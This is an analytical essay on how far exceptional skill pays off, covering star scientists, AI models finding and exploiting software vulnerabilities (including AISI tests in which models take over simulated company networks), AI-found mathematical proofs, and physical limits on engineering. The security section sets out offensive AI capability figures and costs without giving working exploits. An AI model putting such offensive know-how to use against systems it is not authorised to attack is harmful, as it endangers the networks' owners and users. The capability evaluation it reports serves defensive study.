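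The average star had 47 coauthors, so a loss of 5 to 8% per coauthor adds up to roughly the output of two to four average coauthors, on top of the star's own work. In this case, counting only a star's own papers would underestimate the returns to exceptional ability.

But scientists who had never worked with the star published 8% more in the star's field after the star died, according to *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), a blog post about a later study by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin. Their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many came from newcomers to the field. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star, and their work after the death makes up for some of what the field loses.

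Others might also have made the star's discoveries a little later. On 14 February 1876, representatives of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office, and Bell got the patent. Such races turn a small lead into a large difference in credit, so records of patents and famous discoveries exaggerate how much better the winner's work was. They exaggerate the winner's power much less. The patent made Bell rich, even though Gray's design would have served the public well enough.

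Suppose a discovery is worth $10 million a year and someone else would have made it three years later. The person who makes it first has added $30 million, however long people go on using it. The gain is larger when discoveries build on one another. If each of ten discoveries needs the one before, and a researcher shortens each step by a year, the tenth arrives ten years early.

But a head start helps only if someone can use it. Gregor Mendel published the basic rules of heredity in 1866, but he had almost no influence on biology in his lifetime. Biologists largely ignored his work until 1900, when other botanists independently found the same patterns.

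### Extending the curve beyond the best humans

All these studies compare people with other people. Extending their results to a far more capable agent would require a scale of ability that continues past the human range, and IQ is not such a scale because it expresses a person's rank. Test makers convert raw scores to fit a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 1 person in 30,000 reaches a score of 160, which does not mean 60% more ability than a score of 100. The premise that humans differ only slightly in ability is just as hard to quantify. Lubinski and Benbow say that over a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%, which makes the gap between a good scientist and a great one look large.

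Shockley's arithmetic can also give a much smaller gain for an agent that is already very good. Suppose that each of the eight factors is the chance of getting one step right. A researcher who improves from 60% to 90% on every step gets the full 26-fold increase. But going from 90% to perfection on every step adds only a factor of

*1 / 0.9⁸ ≈ 2.3*

In this version of the model, the great researcher is already close to the ceiling. Other factors, such as speed, have no such limit. A researcher who works through problems ten times as fast could produce ten times as much, unless experiments or another bottleneck held them back. Whether greater ability could extend the 26-fold lead depends on which kind of factor produced it, which paper counts don't show.

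High scorers differ from other people in more than their scores. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* reports that interests improve predictions of which careers they choose, and that the balance between mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts the field in which they succeed. Because people's test scores come with differences in motives, education and opportunities, the studies measure the combined effect of all of these. An agent with much more ability might gain less than the human trend implies if it had no laboratory or reputation, or more if it could work without rest or run as thousands of copies.

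The American and Finnish data give no good reason to think that returns to ability flatten just above the level of the best humans. But nobody in the data is far enough above the rest to show how steep the curve is above that level. That evidence has to come from fields in which machines have already overtaken people.

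## Why does finding software flaws reward skill, and can the flaws run out?

In software security, machines already match the best human researchers at much of the work and do it far faster. The work starts with finding vulnerabilities, flaws in software that let someone do what its owner meant to forbid. An attacker who finds one still needs an exploit, a program or input that uses it. Defenders look for the same flaws to repair them. Better AI models helped both sides a great deal in 2026. How long extra skill keeps helping depends on how many flaws there are and how quickly people repair known ones.

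### What makes the returns high

Software has few of the obstacles that flatten returns elsewhere. Anyone can read all the code of an open-source program, so the information needed to find its flaws is available. Running the program to test a suspected flaw takes seconds and needs no laboratory. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers at Anthropic put a program on an isolated computer and ask an AI model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, picks out places where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and repeats. Many copies can work at once, each starting from a different file. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

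Success is also easy to check. Many serious flaws make a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch, and an automatic tool can detect this as it happens. Anthropic used such a tool to screen 112 reports of flaws in the Firefox browser from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. An agent that can tell when it has succeeded can try thousands of ideas and discard the failures, which a politician can't do with campaigns in front of the same voters.

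A single discovery can also matter in many places, because every copy of a program has the same flaws. Anthropic's model found a flaw that had been in FFmpeg for 16 years, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on that program. Human reviewers had missed the flaw, and so had fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program millions of random inputs to detect crashes.

Some flaws lack such a check. If an online shop lets customers use the same voucher twice, the program breaks an unwritten rule without crashing or corrupting memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these logic bugs are harder to find because they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Returns to skill may therefore be lower for logic bugs, at least until someone finds a good way to check for them.

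### How much better models did

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla describes two searches for security flaws in its Firefox browser in early 2026. The first used Claude Opus 4.6 and led to fixes for 22 flaws. The second used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners, and led to fixes for 271. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as the world's best security researchers, and reported that the model had found nothing an elite human couldn't have found.

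Greater skill explains only part of the jump from 22 to 271. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that spending on the search for flaws also rose sharply. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview on important software, came with up to $100 million in model credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort behind them.

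Tests of exploit writing compare the models more fairly, because each model gets the same flaws. Anthropic asked both models to exploit vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs inside web pages. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds results from two academic benchmarks. ExploitGym has 898 flaws that developers have since repaired, and allows two hours for each. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and automatically scores how much control the model gains.

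| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits, in repeated attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym tasks solved, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

All the models in ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but they differed in the later stages, which an attacker must also complete before a flaw is of much use. Mythos Preview often got that far, and Opus 4.6 hardly ever did. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Ordinary progress would therefore have produced a similar model within about a year, even though the table looks like a change in kind.

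Later results continue the trend. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, completed 36.7% of the runs in a test of whole attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. In August, the security company XBOW built a complete exploit for Chrome in six days, and Google paid a $250,000 reward for it. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) estimates that the same job took a team of four six to nine months before language models, and reports that XBOW's own first attempt took two months. These are a vendor's figures, but Google's reward is good evidence that the exploit worked. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a Google analysis suggesting that AI also finds more dangerous flaws than people do, since the flaws it found were more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

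### An attack on a simulated company

A real attack takes more than one exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. Each model could use up to 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

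The Decoder reported in April that, with 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model took over that network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts.

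AISI also estimates time horizons, like METR's but at 80% reliability, for shorter security tasks. In February it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. Both nearly always completed the test's longest tasks, which take a human expert up to 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure them properly. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the skill itself has reached a limit.

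But AISI's test networks have no defenders. The model starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. At a real company, someone might notice the intruder partway through the attack and disconnect it. The results so far show that models can take over a weakly protected network, but not how well they would do against competent defenders. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its tests.

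### What a logarithmic return costs

More tokens mean more attempts, more checking and longer plans. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If *T* is the number of tokens and *P* the chance of success, then

*P = a + b × log₂ T*

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A budget 25 times as large is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

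An average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10. If the cost rises in proportion to the budget, the figures are as follows:

| Tokens per run | Chance of success | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |
| 1.25 billion | 55% | $250 | $455 |

The last row extends the curve well beyond AISI's tests, and the curve must flatten at some point because success can't exceed 100%. Going from the second row to the third costs $240 more per run and adds 25 percentage points to the success rate, so the extra spending pays off if a success is worth more than $960. A hobbyist might stop at the second row, but someone competing for a $250,000 reward would go to the third, and well past it if the curve held.

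Many short runs can't solve everything that a long run can, so the first row is not the best option it appears to be. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that the pattern may not extend to other fields, and that METR's results suggest it doesn't hold for all software engineering.

A logarithmic return also makes skill more valuable, because a better model can match a weaker one that uses many more tokens. On the simulated company network, giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens added about six steps. Switching to Mythos Preview at the same token budget added another six. If Opus 4.6 had kept improving at the same rate, it would have needed about a billion tokens to match what Mythos Preview did with 100 million.

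### Estimating how many flaws are left

This skill is useful only while there are flaws left to find. If flaws are sparse, each repair noticeably reduces the number left for attackers, and a thorough enough search could find them all, but if they are dense, attackers will find more no matter what defenders repair. The security writer Dan Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market. Bruce Schneier called them plentiful but thought removing the easy ones would still make software much safer.

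Biologists have a method for counting fish that they can't see. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If *n₁* is the size of the first catch, *n₂* the size of the second and *m* the number of marked fish in the second, then *m/n₂* should be close to the marked share of the whole pond, *n₁/N*. Rearranging gives the capture-recapture estimate

*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

If 100 fish are marked and a second catch of 50 includes 10 of them, the estimated population is 500. A small overlap means most of the fish are still uncaught.

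Google uses two automated systems to search new code in V8 for vulnerabilities. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, with BigSleep, which uses a language model to review code. From April to September 2026, Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and BigSleep found 45. Based on the bug reports, the overlap was 25%. Groß thinks this method tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at about 60%.

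The estimate depends heavily on which total those percentages refer to. The table shows results for two possible totals, the fuzzer's 37 flaws and all the different flaws the two systems found between them. The calculations also apply the 60% to the six-month counts, although that figure comes from a different set of flaws.

| Overlap | Taken as a share of | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Still unfound |
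|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | all different flaws found | 16 | 66 | 102 | 36 |
| 25% | the fuzzer's 37 | 9 | 73 | 180 | 107 |
| 60% | all different flaws found | 31 | 51 | 54 | 3 |
| 60% | the fuzzer's 37 | 22 | 60 | 75 | 15 |

Depending on the assumptions, the two systems found nearly everything or less than half. The formula also assumes that finding a flaw with one system makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it. If both are good at the same flaws, *m* is too large and *N* comes out too low. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 150 hard ones, and each system finds 80% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Each finds 40, the expected overlap is 32, and the estimate is

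*40 × 40 / 32 = 50*

The formula has counted the easy flaws perfectly and missed the other 150.

The estimate could also be too high. Fuzzers and language models have different blind spots, which reduces the overlap between their findings and raises the estimate. The overlap also shrinks when engineers repair a flaw soon after one system reports it, because the other can no longer find it. The figures can't establish whether V8's flaws are nearly used up, but they do show that developers are still adding new ones, at least 50 or so in six months, even though V8 is one of the most carefully tested programs in the world.

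### Do repeated searches find less?

Mozilla expects the search for flaws to end because "the defects are finite" and defenders can now find them all. It argues that engineers design a browser in separate parts so that people can reason about each one, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. Mozilla adds in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code and people can no longer follow it, flaws could become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

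In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues that more flaws always remain. Spring starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do, including whether they ever do something insecure. Spring concludes that nobody can make a complete list of a program's vulnerabilities and that the supply is in practice unlimited.

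That conclusion is stronger than Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out one method that works on all programs, but programmers can still write a particular program simply enough to prove that it lacks a given kind of flaw. Spring mentions that such proofs are easier when programmers write them together with the program, but most commercial software has none. Spring also argues, without relying on Turing, that what counts as a vulnerability depends on what the owner meant to forbid. Some servers are meant to answer questions from anyone on the internet, while in others doing so is a security flaw. The list of vulnerabilities can therefore grow even if nobody changes the code.

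Mozilla could be right that the flaws are finite, and Spring could be right that nobody will find them all. The practical question is whether further searches yield less, as they have in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Developers had checked curl with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it, and according to Epoch AI the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes a later batch of 34 reports from Anthropic, of which curl's developers rejected 19, accepted six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

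The opposite happened in radare2, a program-analysis tool with over a million lines of code and one main developer, who writes under the name pancake. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that pancake had already fixed everything OpenAI's security tool found early in 2026 when Anthropic's scanner sent 372 new reports in October. Pancake spotted no false alarms among them. Looking for similar mistakes near the reported ones brought the total to about 1,500, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign.

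If repeated searches with the same method find fewer and fewer flaws, the flaws are probably running out. The radare2 reports and the second search of Firefox used different methods from the earlier searches, so they show that those searches missed a lot, but not how much is left. Curl's history suggests that intensive searching can use up the serious flaws first, though few programs have been searched that intensively.

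In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and the tools before it found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs they examined. That would leave between 25 and 43 for every 100 found, so no later model could find as many in the same code. Chauvin reasons that nobody had ever searched most of these programs, and that severe flaws are usually easy to see for someone reading the right piece of code. The guess is least certain for flaws that depend on the exact timing of events and for weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. The 372 reports about radare2 came after this guess, but they don't refute it. The subtitle of pancake's post calls all of them critical, but the post doesn't break them down by severity, and the one report it shows in detail is rated high, a step below critical. Pancake also doesn't say what share of the flaws the earlier tool had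 found.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that its models find in open-source software, and by 2 November it showed these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
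| Reported to the developers | 5,087 |
| Repaired in a released version | 629 |

Developers had repaired about 12% of the reported flaws. In May, they had repaired 97 of 1,596, according to a message by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Since then, Anthropic had reported about 149 flaws a week and developers had repaired about 23, so the number awaiting repair had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic's own bottleneck is the human review of candidate flaws before reporting. Anthropic has also confirmed flaws that it hasn't had time to report.

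VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 repairs. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), that number comes from a status label in Anthropic's public record, while the 629 include every repair that developers have released, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick also cautions that the firms' 94.2% confirmation rate applies only to the 17% of candidates they reviewed, and that it includes real flaws that developers don't intend to fix. The 12% also has weaknesses. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without outside review, so some may be false alarms.

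Severity is also in dispute. In one analysis VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while developers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic suggested. But attackers leave most vulnerabilities unused, and the catalogue can't show what would have happened if attackers had found these flaws first.

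Some developers repair flaws much faster. Mozilla had more than 100 developers working on its 271 flaws and fixed them in time for a single release. Pancake fixed about 200 in four days with the help of AI, after an employer set aside two weeks for the job. KIberblick runs its own small search, in which people check every finding before reporting it, and developers have repaired 80% of its 120 findings. The main limit on repairs therefore seems to be skilled people's time, which most volunteer projects don't have.

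AI can write repairs too, but they are harder to check than the flaws. One crash proves that a flaw exists, but no single test proves that a repair blocks every route to it and keeps the program working. Pancake found that Anthropic's suggested repairs often treated the symptom and left similar flaws nearby. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities under various conditions. Both models had low success rates, where success meant blocking every known route without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, but the problem is wider than these two models. In *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, Markovic (2026) reports that a growing share of security fixes are incomplete or can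 be bypassed.

Even a good repair creates a period of danger, because publishing it reveals that the old version has a flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly models could turn published repairs into exploits. Mythos Preview received 18 repairs to Firefox's JavaScript engine and built exploits for 8 of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. It also built exploits for 8 of 21 flaws in Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000. The Firefox tests used only the engine, not the full browser, and a real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection.

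People install repairs much more slowly than that. For the Firefox flaws, the median wait between the public repair and the release containing it was 19 days. Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices, and forces them to restart on day 11. Some repairs never reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but left out of a released version. Looking for these gaps, once very hard, is now very easy.

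### Who gains first, and who gains later

An attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders haven't repaired. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them independently, and defenders repair a share *r* of what they find. The number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

*N × p × (1 − r × p)*

The table gives the result for 100 flaws, first with every known flaw repaired and then with one in eight repaired, which is close to the share repaired on Anthropic's dashboard.

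| Share that each side finds | All repaired | One in eight repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | about 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, equal progress on both sides helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. If defenders repair only one in eight of the flaws they find, equal progress keeps helping attackers. The calculation leaves out new code and treats the two searches as independent. Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who use the same AI model to find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders as long as they repaired what they found.

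Defenders also do better if they get the stronger model first, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. If they find and repair 90 of 100 flaws while attackers find 20, only two usable flaws remain. Such a lead is temporary, and in May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could gain in the short run but expect defenders to gain more in the end. They point to fuzzers, which raised the same fears when they were new and are now a standard tool of defence. Defenders can also search code before anyone else has it. Project Zero (2024), Google's team of security researchers, observed about its own early AI system that attackers have no chance to use a flaw that developers fix before release. Users don't have to install a repair either, so there is no period when they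 are exposed to the flaw.

Chauvin also expects finding flaws to favour defenders eventually, after a rough 2026 and 2027, but thinks writing exploits mostly helps attackers for as long as they have flaws to exploit. In 2025 the authorities rated about 4,000 new vulnerabilities as critical, while the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited grew by about 240. If that gap exists mainly because attackers lacked the time to exploit the rest, it will shrink as exploits become quicker to write.

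The long run will also arrive much later for some machines than for others. Browsers update themselves, but industrial controllers and medical devices often wait for scheduled maintenance, and some can't be updated at all. Many small organisations were safe only because they weren't worth a skilled attacker's time. An AI agent that can break into networks cheaply makes them worth attacking, and Chauvin thinks this threat could last long after flaws become scarce. For a world in which flaws never run out, Spring advises distributing repairs quickly and building systems that keep working after a break-in. A hospital with old equipment needs both even if Mozilla is right about Firefox.

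## How far can skill go in mathematics and engineering design?

Searching for software flaws is rewarding partly because a computer can confirm a discovery in seconds. Mathematicians now have a similar advantage because they can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI systems made enormous progress in mathematics during 2026. But mathematicians can also prove that no better method exists, and physical laws limit what engineers can design, so these fields have some of the clearest ceilings as well as some of the steepest gains.

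### Proofs and programs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. Three months before the release, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not settle the question.

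*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof took months of expert-guided work and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it only as 17 million lines of Lean, which could be checked in a day, faster than anyone could read them. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that further checks on university computers confirmed both the original and a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, released five days later.

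One of Rubinstein's checkers went through the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and intermediate results) on which the original proof depends. Without a checker, an author who got each of them right 999,999 times in a million would probably still have failed:

*0.999999^1,484,729 ≈ 0.23*

With a checker, the author finds out about a wrong step at once and tries again.

Cheap checking also changes how often an agent needs to be right. If an attempt costs *a*, a check costs *c* and a share *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost of one confirmed success is

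*(a + c) / p*

Suppose an attempt costs $10 and one in a thousand works. If a computer can check each attempt for 10 cents, a success costs about $10,000. If an expert has to spend $5,000 worth of time checking each attempt, a success costs about $5 million.

Programmers can easily check a rewrite of an existing program by running both versions and comparing the results. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The move covered about 535,000 lines of Zig and took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated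 that it would once have taken a team one or two years, so by that estimate AI made the job roughly three to seven times as fast. The AI cost about $120,000.

In both fields, the check covers only part of the job. Comparing two programs shows whether they behave alike in the cases someone tries, but not whether users would prefer a program that behaved differently. Lean confirms that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

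OpenAI's release of more than 370 results on 6 October had the same problem on a larger scale. Most came from a single prompt, according to Torres. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. One specialist could not read the paper on her own main research problem without help from AI. People's time to study results has become a bottleneck in mathematics, much as repairs have in software security.

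Most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many had published theorems that assumed it. The proof removes the assumption, and its methods may lead to further results, but it doesn't directly let anyone do something new in the physical world. A faster algorithm might, so algorithms are a better test of how much power mathematical skill brings.

### How a proof ended the gains in Fourier transforms

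The Fourier transform shows which frequencies a signal contains. MRI scanners, audio formats and mobile phones all depend on it. Computing it directly from the definition takes about *N*² steps for *N* samples. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which takes about *N* log₂ *N* steps.

For nearly sixty years, people could only modestly reduce the number of arithmetic operations in the FFT. Alman and Rao, in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*, lowered it from about 5*N* log *N* in Cooley and Tukey's method to 3.75*N* log *N*, a reduction of a quarter. OpenAI's October release contained the first method to reduce the power of the logarithm, from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. Ignoring constants, that saves about one hundredth of a step out of 30 billion when *N* is a billion. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier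 Transform*, called the method faster in a "VERY theoretical sense".

Seven weeks later OpenAI halved the power of the logarithm and proved that nobody could reduce it further. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, sets out the result. It applies to linear circuits, in which each step, or gate, takes two numbers already available and forms a weighted sum of them. Every such circuit needs at least a constant times *N*√(log *N*) gates. In the other direction, *N*(log *N*)^(½+ε) gates are enough, where ε can be any positive number, however small. Leaving out ε and all the constants, the gain over the FFT is

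*N log N / (N√(log N)) = √(log N)*

For a billion samples, log *N* is about 29.9 and its square root about 5.5.

| Method | Steps for a billion samples, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 1,000,000,000 billion |
| FFT (1965) | 30 billion |
| New method (2026) | 5.5 billion |
| One step per sample | 1 billion |

The FFT reduced the work by a factor of about 33 million, and the new method reduces it by at most another 5.5. The second gain had to be small because each output depends on every sample, so no circuit can use much less than one gate per sample (last row). That left room for at most about a 30-fold improvement at this size after 1965. Under the new lower bound, a mathematician of unlimited ability could still improve the constants but couldn't find a linear circuit that beats *N*√(log *N*) by a growing factor.

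Phones are unlikely to benefit soon from even the factor of 5.5. Maier points out that the paper gives no explicit constants for the new method and no implementation. Gate counts also leave out the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which is most of a real FFT's running time.

A proved bound holds only for the operations its proof allows. *A modified split-radix FFT with reduced arithmetic complexity*, an older paper, treated *N* log *N* as a proved minimum, and the new method uses fewer steps than that. There is no contradiction, because the earlier proofs all made extra assumptions. The oldest of them, which Jacques Morgenstern published in 1973, covers circuits that never multiply by a constant larger than 1. In outline, it measures a set of *N* weighted sums by its determinant, a number that describes how much the set stretches volumes. With small constants, each gate can at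 most double the largest determinant available, so *g* gates can reach at most 2^*g*. The Fourier transform has a determinant of size *N*^(*N*/2), which gives

*2^g ≥ N^(N/2), so g ≥ (N/2) log N*

Morgenstern's proof is still correct, so the new method must use larger constants. These can magnify rounding errors, which is another reason a smaller gate count may not make a better program. The new bound allows constants of any size, but it still doesn't cover methods that do more than form weighted sums.

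Matrix multiplication followed the same course. Multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Many researchers expected the power to fall eventually to 2, making multiplying matrices almost as quick as writing them down. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's result that the best possible power is 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, again ignoring constants, the school method takes a trillion steps and the best possible method takes a billion. A power of 2 would have made it 100 million, so the result showed ten times less room for improvement at this size than many researchers had expected.

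### How close engineers are to physical limits

Physical laws set comparable bounds on machines, and the distance to them varies enormously.

Error-correcting codes add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair what noise has damaged. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a channel of bandwidth *B*, whose signal is *R* times as strong as its noise, can reliably carry at most

*C = B × log₂(1 + R)*

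bits per second. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues reported a code that, in simulations, needed only 0.04 decibels more signal power than this limit requires. A decibel is a logarithmic unit, and 0.04 of them means 0.9% more power. A perfect code could therefore save less than 1%. The simulated code worked on blocks of about ten million bits, and there is somewhat more room where messages must be short. Otherwise, engineers who want to send more data have to change the channel itself. Doubling the bandwidth at the same *R*, for example, doubles the capacity.

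Engines that turn heat into work have a limit that Sadi Carnot described in 1824. If an engine takes in heat at temperature *T*ₕ and gives off waste heat at *T*꜀, both measured from absolute zero, its efficiency is at most

*1 − T꜀/Tₕ*

The gas in an advanced power-station turbine enters at about 1,600 °C (1,873 kelvin). If the surroundings are at 15 °C (288 kelvin), the largest share of the heat that any engine could turn into work is 1 − 288/1,873, or about 85%. The best gas-fired plants, which also use the turbine's exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, turn about 64% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A perfect design would get about 1.3 times as much electricity from the same fuel.

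The real room for improvement is smaller, because Carnot's formula assumes that all the heat enters at the highest temperature. In a gas turbine, the burning fuel heats air that leaves the compressor at perhaps 480 °C. An ideal engine heated evenly from that temperature to 1,600 °C would be about 77% efficient, or 1.2 times as efficient as the best plants. Better materials could raise this limit by allowing higher temperatures, but no plant can deliver more energy than its fuel contains, so even unlimited skill could not get more than 56% more energy from the same fuel than the best plants do now.

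Computers are much further from their limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws about 700 watts and can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits (a rough guess), the H100 uses about 240,000 times Landauer's minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation.

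| Design | Best so far | Physical limit | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 0.9% above minimum power | Shannon | less than 1% less power |
| Gas-fired power plants | 64% efficient | Carnot, about 85% | 1.3 times the electricity |
| Computer chips (H100) | 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation | Landauer, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 240,000 times the operations |

Nobody knows how to build a chip that comes close to the last figure. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that chips made from the present type of transistor could become only about 200 times more efficient. Going further would take a different technology. A machine that erased almost no information could in principle use even less energy than the table shows, since Landauer's limit applies only to erasure.

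So an engineer far better than any human could do almost nothing to reduce the power that long-message codes need, but could cut the fuel use of power stations a little and improve computing a great deal, given the means to build and test the designs. Each limit applies to only one measure of quality, so a designer who can't make a turbine much more efficient might still make it much cheaper or quicker to build.

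### Lattice cryptography

In cryptography, a proof that a problem is hard can be as valuable as a faster way to solve it, because people who send secret messages want to be sure that no attacker, however clever, can read them in a reasonable time. Lattice cryptography is a leading way to protect messages against future quantum computers. It relies on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, such as finding the grid point closest to a given location.

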